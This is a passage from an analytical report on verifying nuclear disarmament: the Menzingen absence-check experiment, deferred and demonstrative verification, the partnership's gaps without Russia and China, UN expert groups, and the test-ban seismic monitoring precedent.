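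Some specialists in landmine clearance, who face a related problem, are working on a more specific test. *Meeting Minutes ITG 28 May 2026 Explosive Substance Detection* (2026), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), records a presentation by Nick Cutmore of the Australian company MRead, whose device sends a pulse of radio waves into the ground and detects a resonance unique to each type of explosive molecule. This would avoid confusing explosives with plastics. But metal blocks radio waves, so the device could not detect explosive inside a closed metal container, and a host would also worry about sending radio pulses into a weapon with electrical detonators. The demining work therefore does little to close the partnership's gap, although it may help inspectors search a room or check explosive that the host has already removed.

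A treaty could probably work without a reliable test for explosives, but inspectors would then find it harder to tell a complete warhead from a plutonium component in a similar container. A host with old components in storage could present them as warheads, receive credit for dismantling them, and keep the same number of real weapons.

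## Could disarmament be verified without measuring warheads?

Shielding and explosives cause so much trouble because inspectors have to find out what is in a warhead container without opening it. Some specialists think governments could avoid this task by agreeing on things that are easier to check. Pavel Podvig, a physicist at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, has worked out several ways to do so.

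Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, argues that a treaty that counts individual warheads would be extremely difficult to carry out. When Washington and Moscow briefly discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads in 2020, Russia rejected the American verification proposals as too intrusive. Ritchie (2022), in *Constructing verification*, makes the more political criticism that people put technical procedures first because they think of disarmament as a contest between adversaries, and that this makes disarmament seem less feasible than it is. That may be true, but governments that distrust each other will still want evidence.

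### Checking that the weapons have gone

Podvig's proposal for absence checks starts with non-strategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range bombs and missile warheads that no US-Russian treaty has limited. In 2023 Russia had about 1,800 of them and the United States had about 230, including about 100 at air bases in Europe. In peacetime neither country keeps these weapons on its aircraft or missiles. Russia stores them at 12 large national sites and about 35 smaller ones near military bases.

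Under the proposal, Russia would move all of these weapons to the national sites. The United States would bring its weapons home or move them to central stores in Europe. Inspectors would then visit the emptied sites near the bases. Since they would never see a weapon, neither government would have to reveal the number or design of its weapons.

Podvig assumes that both countries look after their weapons responsibly and so keep them in guarded bunkers, which satellites can easily recognise. Inspectors would therefore need to visit only a limited number of known sites. Earlier US-Russian missile treaties gave inspectors no right to search undeclared sites, and Podvig notes that neither side tried to hide a site that should have been open to inspection.

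The main drawback is that the warheads remain intact. Russia could drive its weapons back to the bases, although other countries would probably notice and have some time to react. Inspectors would also miss any weapons kept outside the declared sites. According to Podvig, Russian troops can probably keep warheads out of storage for days and perhaps weeks, so a cheating government could keep them on trucks until the inspectors left.

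### The Menzingen inspection

UNIDIR tested such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former Swiss air defence base near Menzingen, in the canton of Zug. The Swiss Armed Forces provided the site, and Spiez Laboratory supplied the radioactive sources. Princeton University designed one of the detectors, and the Open Nuclear Network obtained satellite images. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland supported the project. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts and six observed.

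The inspectors announced their visit by email on 6 March but disclosed only their point of entry, Lucerne. They named the base on the morning of 8 March, when they met the hosts at Lucerne station. From then on the rules required a lockdown, during which the hosts could not move containers or vehicles large enough to hold a weapon.

At the base, the hosts handed over a site plan showing which buildings could hold nuclear weapons. The inspectors checked it on foot in two teams and found several structures missing from the plan. One was a bunker identical to those marked as possible weapon stores. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors photographed and measured its doors and recorded a formal challenge.

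They then searched two of the marked bunkers, checking for false walls and opening boxes. One inspector lifted part of a plastic container, which suggested it weighed less than 100 kilograms and so was unlikely to hold a weapon. The inspectors also selected two closed items for radiation measurements.

The organisers prepared four containers in separate bunkers for these measurements. The inspectors did not know which were empty. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) gives the results. The neutron counts in the table, unlike the gamma counts, include background radiation.

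| Contents | Detector | Count | Alarm level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neutron | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
| Californium-252 | Neutron | 4,485 | 28 | Correct alarm |
| Nothing | Gamma, plutonium range | 130 | 146 | Absence confirmed |
| Depleted uranium | Gamma, uranium range | 1,744 | 52 | Correct alarm |

To set the neutron alarm, the inspectors counted background neutrons for 150 seconds and got 13. Such counts vary at random by roughly their square root, so the rule was to add four times the square root to the background:

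13 + 4 × √13 = 27.4, rounded up to 28

The empty container exceeded this level because neutrons leaked in from the californium in the next bunker. After the organisers removed the sources, the count in the same bunker was only 1.5. The inspectors had measured the background outdoors because they could not move the container out of the way. If they had measured it inside, with the californium still next door, they would probably have counted about 45 neutrons and set the alarm at 72, and the container would have passed.

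Because of the alarm, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at the site. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment. Summary* (2023) does not mention this, although the full report describes it in detail. The layout of the test partly caused this result, because there was californium in the next bunker. A base with no nuclear material would not have had any there, and if a base was supposed to be empty, an alarm set off by material in the next bunker would be worth investigating.

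To detect uranium, the Princeton device measured gamma rays of about 1,001 keV from uranium-238. Weapon-grade uranium contains a little of this isotope, whose rays are harder to block than those of uranium-235. The uranium container held depleted-uranium projectiles with about 800 grams of uranium-238, the amount in 11 or 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The inspectors also placed a caesium source behind each container and measured how much of its radiation came through. If a host had lined a container with thick lead, the device would have given an inconclusive result instead of a pass.

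The device cleared the other empty container, but it would have raised another false alarm with just 16 more counts in the plutonium range. Lepowsky and colleagues think the likely reason is that the inspectors pointed the detector at a wall for the background reading and at the doors for the measurement.

Lepowsky and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could exploit the same weakness by hiding a radioactive source nearby while the inspectors measure the background, then removing it. If this raised the background from 13 counts to 400, the alarm level would rise from 28 to 480, and a container that should have failed might pass. Inspectors could make the trick harder by searching the walls and measuring the background at several points. A host might also store weapons partly disassembled, so inspectors may have to check quite small containers.

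The satellite images were meant to show whether anyone could empty the base before the inspectors arrived. The Open Nuclear Network approached six commercial companies, and two were able to take images of the base in the 44 hours between the inspectors' email and their expected arrival. They took four, the first about 25 hours after the email, and three of the four were taken within half an hour of each other. Two were radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud.

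One radar image, from the evening of 7 March, showed what may have been a vehicle on an exit ramp. Podvig's report treats this as a possible breach of the lockdown, but according to the exercise's timetable, the lockdown did not start until the next morning. The image would still have been useful in a real inspection, because a host with weapons to hide would probably start moving them as soon as it heard inspectors were coming.

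Four satellite images leave long gaps in coverage. Podvig replies that a host cannot know when a commercial satellite is taking images, and that a state clearing out a whole store would need many vehicles and guards. The risk of detection may well deter a government from emptying a large store, but the argument is less convincing for a handful of warheads.

UNIDIR concluded that the experiment demonstrated that the approach was viable. It did show that a small team can search a base of this size in a day without knowing anything secret about nuclear weapons. The blind measurements were also a better test than the NuDiVe exercises, in which nobody seems to have been assigned to cheat. But the organisers put the sources only in containers they had set aside for measurement, so the inspectors never had to find a source hidden elsewhere on the base.

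The experiment also suggested that absence checks are less simple than they had seemed on paper. Podvig concluded that inspectors should have the right to enter every building and should not have to rely on the host's labels. But military bases contain other secrets, and even at this disused one, security rules prevented the scientists from saving their detailed gamma readings or taking them off the site.

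### Counting the material at the end

Absence checks leave the warheads in storage. Deferred verification is meant to verify their elimination, also without letting inspectors examine a warhead. According to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed the approach in 2017 for a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. States would declare all their plutonium and highly enriched uranium, including the material inside warheads, but nobody would check that material until the states had dismantled the warheads.

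In a 2021 version, a disarming state puts all its weapons and dismantlement work into a closed part of its nuclear complex. It declares the total amount of nuclear material inside and nothing else. Inspectors stay outside and measure the material as it comes out, after the state has converted it into forms that reveal nothing about weapon design. At any moment, the following should be true:

declared total = material measured on the way out + material still inside

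Once the state says it has finished, inspectors can go in and confirm that nothing is left. The material they have measured should then equal the declared total.

Suppose a state declares 10,000 kilograms of plutonium but secretly keeps ten warheads containing 4 kilograms each. It can send ten dummies to be dismantled in their place, and no inspector will look at them. But the dummies contain no plutonium, so the final account will be 40 kilograms short. That shortfall exposes the fraud without templates or information barriers.

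However, 40 kilograms is only 0.4% of the total. If the measurements were uncertain by 1%, or 100 kilograms, the inspectors could not tell a missing 40 kilograms from a measurement error. For a small arsenal with 400 kilograms of plutonium, a 1% uncertainty would be 4 kilograms, a single warhead's worth, so the method works better for states with less material.

The state could also leave the 40 kilograms out of its declaration and store them elsewhere from the beginning, so that the account would balance. To detect this, inspectors would have to use old records and physical traces in the state's reactors to work out how much plutonium it had ever made. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) cautions that checks on the history of older facilities involve uncertainties and inconsistencies.

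The 2021 version was designed for Article 4 of the nuclear ban treaty. This article allows a nuclear-armed state to disarm and then join, or to join first and destroy its weapons by a deadline. In 2022, the treaty's parties set that deadline at ten years. The treaty does not specify how inspectors should check the destruction. In his introduction to the volume that contains Ritchie's chapter, Podvig writes that, on the technical side, the state would have to dismantle its weapons, put all production of nuclear material under international control and accept IAEA safeguards. He argues that none of this requires inspectors to learn weapon secrets.

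He also expects inspectors to have other evidence, because a state that gave up nuclear weapons would have to change its military plans and institutions, and outsiders would see those changes. His example is Kazakhstan, which worked with the IAEA, the United States and Russia to remove weapon-grade material and close the Soviet nuclear facilities on its territory. The example supports his point about cooperation, but Kazakhstan never had a weapons programme of its own, so it did not have to account for material from warheads it had built and dismantled.

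The delay is the more serious problem. The partnership's 2017 walkthrough implies a rate of about 20 warheads a year, so one facility would need 25 years to dismantle 500. The state would need three such facilities to meet the ten-year deadline. While dismantlement continued, other governments would know how much material had come out, but would have to trust the state about what remained inside.

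Muti and colleagues argue that verification must reveal cheating early enough for other states to respond, and that states without this assurance have a reason to keep the means to rearm quickly. They were not writing about deferred verification, but their argument applies to it. If two rivals disarmed together under deferred verification, each might hold back some material because it could not yet check the other's.

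### Empty silos and blocked doors

Absence checks and deferred verification need an agreement and foreign inspectors. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, ask what a state could prove without either. In what they call demonstrative verification, the state makes a specific promise, publishes how it will prove that it is keeping the promise, and relies on evidence anyone can check, such as commercial satellite images.

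Their most detailed example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. Every six months it would do the following:

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and adds a long random number to each name. It then publishes a hash of every entry, so that nobody can read the list but the state cannot change it later.
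3. A day before the demonstration, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. One such source, at the University of Chile, uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.
4. The state reveals the two entries, and anyone can check them against the published hashes.
5. A further random number selects one of the two silos, and the state opens it for satellites or a live video broadcast.

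If the state had 150 missiles instead of 100, at least 50 of the 200 supposedly empty silos would be loaded, so a random draw would have a 25% chance of picking a loaded one. The chance of exposure would be 44% after a year and about 90% after four years. The state could try to empty 50 silos before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig think other countries would probably notice.

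The state could cheat more easily by listing some empty silos twice. With 150 missiles it has 150 empty silos, so it can fill the 200 places by repeating 50 names. The random numbers give the repeated names different hashes, and every silo the state has to open is empty. The state is caught only if the two entries drawn have the same name, a 1 in 400 chance. Over ten years and 20 demonstrations, the chance of catching it is about 5%. Patton and Podvig recognise the problem and call the chance "rather small", but do not calculate it. If the state had to reveal 20 entries each time instead of two, the chance would be more than a third per demonstration, but the state would also reveal the positions of many more empty silos.

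A day's notice may also be too long to guarantee, as they say it does, that the state cannot remove a missile from the chosen silo. They estimate that removing the warhead section takes at least several hours and the missile itself several more, so a prepared crew might finish in time. Shorter notice would solve this problem.

Patton and Podvig's proposal for stored weapons is simpler. A state could put concrete blocks or shipping containers in front of its bunker doors and let other governments use radar satellites to check that they stay there. This could be useful in a crisis, when those governments want to know whether the state is getting its weapons ready. Radar reflectors on the blocks might show movements of a few millimetres, but tests are still needed to find out whether a satellite could detect that someone had moved a block and put it back. Patton and Podvig outline field experiments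 for both the silos and the bunkers but report no results.

A government can start using these methods without waiting for its rivals. Independent experts estimated in 2025 that China had recently built about 350 silos and loaded only around 30 of them. China could use the silo procedure to show that most of these silos were empty without revealing its exact number of missiles. But the demonstration would cover only what China chose to promise, and it would not cover missiles on trucks and submarines or warheads in storage.

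Other governments may also refuse to accept the evidence. In January 2019, Russia displayed a missile that the United States considered a treaty violation, and American officials stayed away. Patton and Podvig want the procedure published in advance, partly to make such evidence harder to dismiss. They accept that the procedure cannot replace verification under a treaty.

### What measuring a warhead would add

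All these methods leave warheads unexamined, as a defender of the partnership's approach could fairly object. An inspector in an empty bunker learns nothing about warheads stored elsewhere, and deferred accounting may leave governments in doubt for decades. But measuring warheads solves only part of the problem, because it would not reveal any that a state had left off its list.

Measurement is useful against a state that hands over dummy warheads. Under deferred verification, a large enough fraud would show up as missing material at the end. By measuring warheads, inspectors could discover it while the state was still disarming, when other governments could stop their own reductions.

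Whether inspectors need to measure warheads depends on the treaty. If it requires a state to move its weapons away from military bases, inspectors can check that the buildings there are empty. If it requires the state to give up all its weapons and material, they can count the material, provided that other governments are willing to wait. But if it requires the state to dismantle 500 warheads and allows it to keep 500, counting material is not enough. The state could deliver plutonium from its reserves and keep the warheads it claimed to have dismantled, so inspectors would need some way to establish that real warheads had entered the dismantlement process. The partnership has worked on a problem that some treaties would avoid, though a treaty that reduced warheads by a fixed number probably could not.

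The partnership has also considered simpler methods. Podvig based the Menzingen inspection partly on the rules for conventional forces in Europe, and he credits the partnership with being the first to consider those rules for nuclear weapons. By 2024, the partnership's agenda also included options without radiation measurements or information barriers.

The Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification will present more proposals in six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

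## Does the research count without Russia and China?

Most of the methods described so far work only if the state that has the weapons agrees to them. Russia and China have not taken part in the partnership since 2017, so its members have been designing inspections without the governments that have the world's largest and third-largest nuclear arsenals.

### Who has taken part

Russia and China never joined the partnership. They attended Phase I as observers and did not join Phase II, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. Their 2025 papers for the UN do not mention the partnership but suggest why both might have stayed away. Russia objected to sharing weapon secrets with states without nuclear weapons, and objected even more to sharing them with non-governmental organisations. NTI, which helps run the partnership, is a non-governmental organisation.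 China objected to standard models of verification, and the partners had built Phase I around such a model. These explanations are guesses based on documents written seven years later, and worsening relations with Washington may have mattered as much.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025. The table shows each state's role in the partnership and its response to the UN expert group on nuclear disarmament verification, which the General Assembly created in December 2025.

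| State | Warheads | Partnership | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | Observer in Phase I | Voted against; will not take part |
| United States | 5,177 | Co-founder | Voted against |
| China | 600 | Observer in Phase I | Did not vote against or abstain |
| France | 290 | Member | Voted in favour |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Member | Supported the idea in writing |
| India | 180 | No part | Voted in favour, with objections |
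| Pakistan | 170 | No part | Did not vote against or abstain |
| Israel | 90 | No part | Abstained |
| North Korea | 50 | No part | Did not vote against or abstain |

The partnership's three nuclear-armed members have about 46% of the world's nuclear warheads. The six nuclear-armed states outside it have about 54%, and Russia has five-sixths of those.

The members with nuclear weapons have contributed knowledge that the other partners lack. At Jülich, for example, the American laboratory Sandia provided the template machine, and French participants judged what a nuclear-armed state would allow. British officials co-chaired working groups in the first two phases. The United Kingdom also works on verification with the United States, Norway and Sweden in a smaller group called the Quad.

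India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on NTI's list of Phase I participants. In its 2025 reply to the UN, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, India says the scope for technical work may be limited without a treaty. India wants governments to take up verification while negotiating a convention that would eliminate all nuclear weapons by a set date. It suggests studying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole category of weapons and provides for international inspections.

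Pakistan wants a similar convention. Its delegate called the NPT discriminatory and said Pakistan would never join, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a record of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. India also refuses to join. The partnership presents its work to the NPT's parties as a contribution to that treaty, which may make it unattractive to both countries.

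Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly send a weapons expert to discuss how to dismantle them. Its delegate told the committee that disarmament processes must take account of the security situation. North Korea's delegate said the country's constitution had made its nuclear status permanent. Better inspection tools are unlikely to change the policy of a government that rules out disarmament.

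### The United States since 2025

In May 2024, the United States was still planning for a fourth phase of the partnership. The partners met in Oslo in June 2025, more than four months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That October, the United States voted in committee against the proposed UN expert group.

The United States objected to the group's cost, without giving a figure, and said the administration wanted a more efficient UN. Neither point applies to the partnership, which adds nothing to the UN's budget. But the remark that disarmament has no shortage of working groups could apply to it.

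The vote is also weak evidence that the United States is hostile to verification in particular, because it opposed other disarmament texts at the same session. It cast the only vote against the annual resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, saying that parts of the text were inconsistent with its policy or under review.

The explanation of the vote does not mention the partnership, so it neither announces a US withdrawal nor shows how much staff and money the State Department still provides. Staff and money may matter more than formal membership, because the department runs the partnership jointly with NTI and American experts have co-chaired its technical work. Reassigning a few officials could weaken the partnership even if the United States never withdrew.

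### Two expert groups and the price of consensus

Russia and China have been more willing to discuss verification at the UN, where the General Assembly set up two groups of governmental experts on the subject. The first met in Geneva for three one-week sessions in 2018 and 2019, according to the United Nations. The Assembly approved the second in 2019, but the group did its work in 2022 and 2023. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) that Chinese experts took a constructive part in both.

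Both groups adopted their reports by consensus, so every member could block a finding. The second group agreed on a working definition of nuclear disarmament verification and on its main purpose. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the group also stressed the importance of trust and of reviewing existing experience. It could not agree on whether anyone should develop verification methods before a treaty exists, whether states should jointly train more experts, or whether the UN needed a technical group.

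In roughly the same period, the partners held two dismantlement exercises at Jülich and prepared or carried out two measurement campaigns in Mol. The partnership works faster than the UN groups mainly because its members already agree that the research is worth doing, and because nobody has to accept the results. The UN groups also had much less time, since the first met for only three weeks in total. Group size does not explain the difference, because the partnership has about 30 member states, while each UN group had at most 25 experts.

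Russia evidently regards the consensus reports and other texts that its own experts helped to write as authoritative, even decades later. It does not give the partnership's reports this status. Its 2025 paper quotes the second group's conclusion that any verification regime will always depend on a specific treaty. The paper also cites principles that the UN Disarmament Commission approved in 1988, which say that the details of verification depend on the scope and nature of the agreement. So far, however, Russia has used the agreed texts mainly to argue against further work.

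### The new group

Brazil and Norway, which both took part in the partnership's first phase, proposed a UN expert group as the next step. Their *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* argues that earlier initiatives have produced plenty of knowledge, and that a UN group could give that knowledge the standing to be useful in future negotiations. The group would discuss and report but not negotiate, and its conclusions would not be legally binding. Its proposed subjects extended beyond the partnership's usual work on warheads to missiles and other delivery vehicles, and to the closure or conversion of weapons facilities.

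The sponsors first suggested 20 to 25 experts, who would meet for two one-week sessions a year and work only in English to save money. France objected to the language rule, and the sponsors dropped it. France then asked for the group's budget to include interpretation and translation. The Arab Group, which supported the resolution, insisted that the UN should not use its shortage of money as a reason to neglect Arabic. These changes make the group fairer to experts who do not speak English but more expensive, which was Washington's objection.

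The final version, Resolution 80/53, provides for 21 experts. Brazil explained that the group would not start until 2027 so that it would cost nothing in 2026 and governments could discuss its funding when they negotiated the 2027 budget. The text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) calls for the group to report to the General Assembly session that opens in September 2029. The Assembly may then extend the group's work.

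The committee's vote was 167 to 2, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the Assembly's was 170 to 2, with two abstentions each time. Iran and Israel abstained in the Assembly. Iran had also abstained on an earlier verification text, and in its *Explanation of Vote On Draft Resolution* (2021) it complained that the UN chose its governmental experts for political reasons instead of by agreed criteria.

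India voted for the resolution but forced separate votes on several paragraphs. India (2025) said it wanted governmental experts, decisions by consensus and a less detailed programme of work. The Assembly nevertheless kept the paragraph establishing the group by 150 votes to 3. France, which also voted in favour, pointed out that the group's conclusions could not bind states negotiating the verification rules of a future treaty.

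Russia's delegate went further, saying that Russia would not take part in the group. He said that material prepared without Russian experts would carry no authority in any disarmament negotiation involving Russia, and that negotiators would have to work out verification again from scratch. He also called the group ill-timed, given the UN's financial crisis.

In the same speech, he rejected a Mexican resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. He called it premature because countries had not agreed on what AI or human control means, and said that such talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. Russia therefore seems to object not only to particular warhead inspections but also to other states settling the terms before the nuclear powers negotiate.

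China, by contrast, presumably voted for the resolution, since it neither voted against it nor abstained, and it explained its vote to the committee. The resolution did not meet China's conditions. China had wanted the Conference on Disarmament to authorise the group, guide its work and review its mandate, but the resolution only invites the Conference to reflect on the group's report.

In the debate on a separate Japanese resolution, China objected to making openness about nuclear weapons a uniform standard. Its delegate said each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose, according to its circumstances. This supports the suspicion that China's main difficulty with the partnership's approach is the reliance on declarations.

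China may therefore take part in the UN group, where it could examine the partnership's findings without joining an American initiative. The group's weakness would be that the two states that opposed it hold 87% of the world's warheads. Russia has said it will stay out, and the United States did not say in its explanation whether it would allow an expert to participate. This makes the choice of experts important, because if most of them came from the partnership, they would know the subject well, but Russia could easily dismiss their report as the partnership's work under another name.

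### The end of New START

No US-Russian treaty on nuclear arms will be in force when the group begins its work. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in April 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

President Putin proposed in September 2025 that Russia and the United States preserve the status quo on strategic weapons after New START ended. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, presented this to the UN as an important and timely initiative. The two governments could have promised to respect the old limits without allowing inspectors back, so such promises would have done little for verification. The treaty ended in February 2026 with nothing to replace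 it.

By then, American and Russian inspectors had not visited each other's bases for almost six years. Some of those inspectors will have retired or changed jobs. The partnership's exercises can preserve a little of their experience, but only on the American side, and practicing with a friendly host is very different from inspecting a rival's missile base.

The NPT's 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia told the conference that the United States and Israel had dealt the non-proliferation regime a severe blow by attacking Iran, including nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The attack gives governments a reason to doubt that accepting inspectors will make them safer. The partnership's experts can do little about that doubt, because it concerns how other countries behave after an inspection.

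The failure also affects the partnership's diplomatic purpose. Its founders hoped that practical work on verification would help show the NPT's parties that the nuclear-weapon states took disarmament seriously. After three failed conferences in a row, it is hard to argue that the work has had this effect, although the disputes that caused those failures were mostly about other things.

### What a new negotiation could still use

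Russia's threat to start again from scratch should be taken seriously, but the partnership's results would not all suffer equally.

The absence of Russia and China would affect the measurements least. Russian physicists who repeated the Mol measurements with the same detectors and fuel should get about the same results, and they can check the published results without joining the partnership. The accounts of what went wrong at Jülich are also useful to Russia, since a Russian inspector could lose sight of a container because a camera failed.

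Equipment is more difficult, because both sides have to trust it. Russia is unlikely to put a warhead in front of a machine from an American weapons laboratory just because 30 other countries consider it suitable. Russian engineers would want to examine every component or help build a new machine, which could take years. They could learn from the partnership's work what such a machine has to do, but they would probably have to repeat much of the design and testing.

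The inspection rules may be the part of the research least likely to apply to Russia and China. The partners' idea of what a host will tolerate comes from American, British and French officials, and Russian officials might accept or refuse different things. China might not declare how many warheads it has, so inspectors would have no total to compare with the containers they see. The partners can write alternative procedures for such cases, but they have to guess which ones they will need.

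The absence of Russia and China is the main weakness in the argument that a like-minded group can work faster. The partners save time by leaving out the states most likely to object, but negotiators would still have to deal with those objections later. The partners do save time on detectors and seals, where most of the research has to be done anyway. They save less on inspection rules, because much of that work is getting rivals to agree.

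The usefulness of the research also depends on the form of the next treaty. If it is another agreement between Washington and Moscow, the inspectors will be American and Russian, and much of the partnership's work on including states without nuclear weapons will be irrelevant. American negotiators could still use what their experts learned in the partnership, if those experts are still in government. A treaty open to many countries would make more direct use of the partners' procedures, but it would also need the consent of more states that had no part in writing them.

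The partners could do more without Russia and China. They have never tested their procedures on a real warhead, and they would not need either country's permission to do so. The United States could use a few of its retired warheads to test seals, information barriers and inspection rules, with its own scientists acting as inspectors at first so that no secrets leave the country. Russia could still refuse to accept the procedures, but it would have less reason to call them an imitation.

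## Has technical work before a treaty ever led to one?

Two earlier groups of experts studied how to verify an agreement before governments began to negotiate it. The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996, designed and tested the seismic monitoring system that negotiators adopted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1992 and 1993, VEREX assessed ways to verify the ban on biological weapons. Its report led to negotiations, but they collapsed in 2001.

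### Seismologists across the Cold War divide

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The waves reach distant seismograph stations at different times, and from these times analysts can work out where and when the waves started. It is harder to tell whether a bomb or an earthquake caused them.

Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, and considered a network of up to 170 monitoring posts. The network would have left some events unexplained, and inspectors would have had to visit those sites. Rodolfo Console recalls in *The GSE Story* (2025) that the Soviets estimated 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. Nobody built the posts, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

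The Italian seismologist Console, who later belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, traces the group to another meeting in Geneva, in July 1973. After that meeting, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve little, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament set it up on 22 July 1976.

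The group had to specify an international monitoring system, including its stations, communication links and data analysis centres. It had no authority to negotiate a test ban. Dahlman (2013) adds in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that the group had to confine itself to seismic methods for political reasons. He chaired the group from 1983, so he is not a neutral judge of its success.

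Twenty-seven countries attended at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and both German states. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined within about a year, and Chinese experts were taking part by 1986.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a test ban from 1977 to 1980, so VERTIC's statement that there was "little or no political appetite" for one when the group began is too strong for the first few years. But the talks failed, and the seismologists kept meeting for four weeks a year with no negotiations under way.

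### Three worldwide tests

The experts ran many small trials and three large ones, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 after a year, later 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 127 after a year, later 133 |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington, Canberra | Arlington, near Washington |
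| Main data | Arrival times and strengths of waves | The same, plus digital recordings of the waves | Continuous digital recordings |

In 1984, the stations sent their readings over the network that weather services use to exchange data. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), 74% of the messages reached the data centres at first, and 83% after the centres asked for missing ones to be resent. The rate was 96% for Europe but 40% for Peru. The group had planned a fourth data centre in Lima, but there was too little time to prepare it and the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

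The second test exposed a problem with the design. Four centres analysed the same data separately and then tried to reconcile their results, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The bulletins were usually a day or two late, and sometimes more than two weeks. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America poorly.

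Partly because of these results, the experts replaced the several centres with one. They also divided the stations into about 50 primary ones, which would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary ones, which would send it on request.

The group tried out this version in its third test. After a year, Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, reported in *Monitoring a CTBT* that a single centre could handle the data, and that in regions with enough stations the network detected about as much as theory predicted. The network could not yet locate every event on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, an area about 36 kilometres across. Ringdal also found that recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and that methods for proving data authentic needed more work.

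### What the test-ban negotiators used

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the treaty in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted it in September 1996. The negotiators took over the two-tier network and the single data centre. By January 1996, most of the primary seismic stations proposed for the treaty were already taking part in the third test. Dahlman says the seismic system was also a template for the treaty's other monitoring methods, which detect sound in the oceans, sound in the air and radioactive traces. The test centre in Arlington kept running until the treaty's organisation in Vienna could take over its software. Many of the group's members went on to work for the organisation or represent their governments there.

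This is good evidence that experts can prepare verification before a negotiation. It also weakens Russia's claim that such preparation is premature, because Soviet scientists ran one of the data centres in 1984, ten years before the talks started. But the experts ran the most realistic test, which used the design that the negotiators adopted, during the talks. China and Russia could fairly reply that much of the useful work happened once there was a treaty to work towards.

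The seismologists also had an easier subject. A test ban would require someone to detect underground explosions whatever its other terms, so the group could design a system without knowing those terms. Daily earthquakes provided signals for testing it, and the recordings were useful to science whether or not governments ever banned nuclear testing.

The group also put off the most contentious question, how to tell explosions from earthquakes. It had not yet studied this by 1991, although the leaders of its own study groups considered it crucial for governments. No one tried to hide an explosion from the network during the three tests, either. The treaty handles the problem by giving every party the data and letting each judge what happened.

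A tested monitoring system did not bring the treaty into force either. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and several other countries whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it. In *The CTBT*, Dahlman (2006) described a nearly complete network of more than 300 stations in about 90 countries, and a treaty still far from taking effect. Twenty years later, the CTBTO (2026), the preparatory organisation in Vienna, was still preparing for the treaty to take effect. The seismologists' work led more clearly to a monitoring system than to a binding agreement.

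### VEREX and the 21 measures

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, many of the convention's parties wanted to add them. The United States blocked negotiations because it thought an international system could not verify the ban. Ward (2004) explains in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States accepted a technical study as a compromise.

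The study group, open to all parties, held four two-week sessions between March 1992 and September 1993. Russia and the United States both took part. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring of a site. The experts considered what information each would provide, what it would cost, whether it would expose commercial secrets and whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work. That distinction is difficult in biology because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the ban depends largely on what the bacteria are for.

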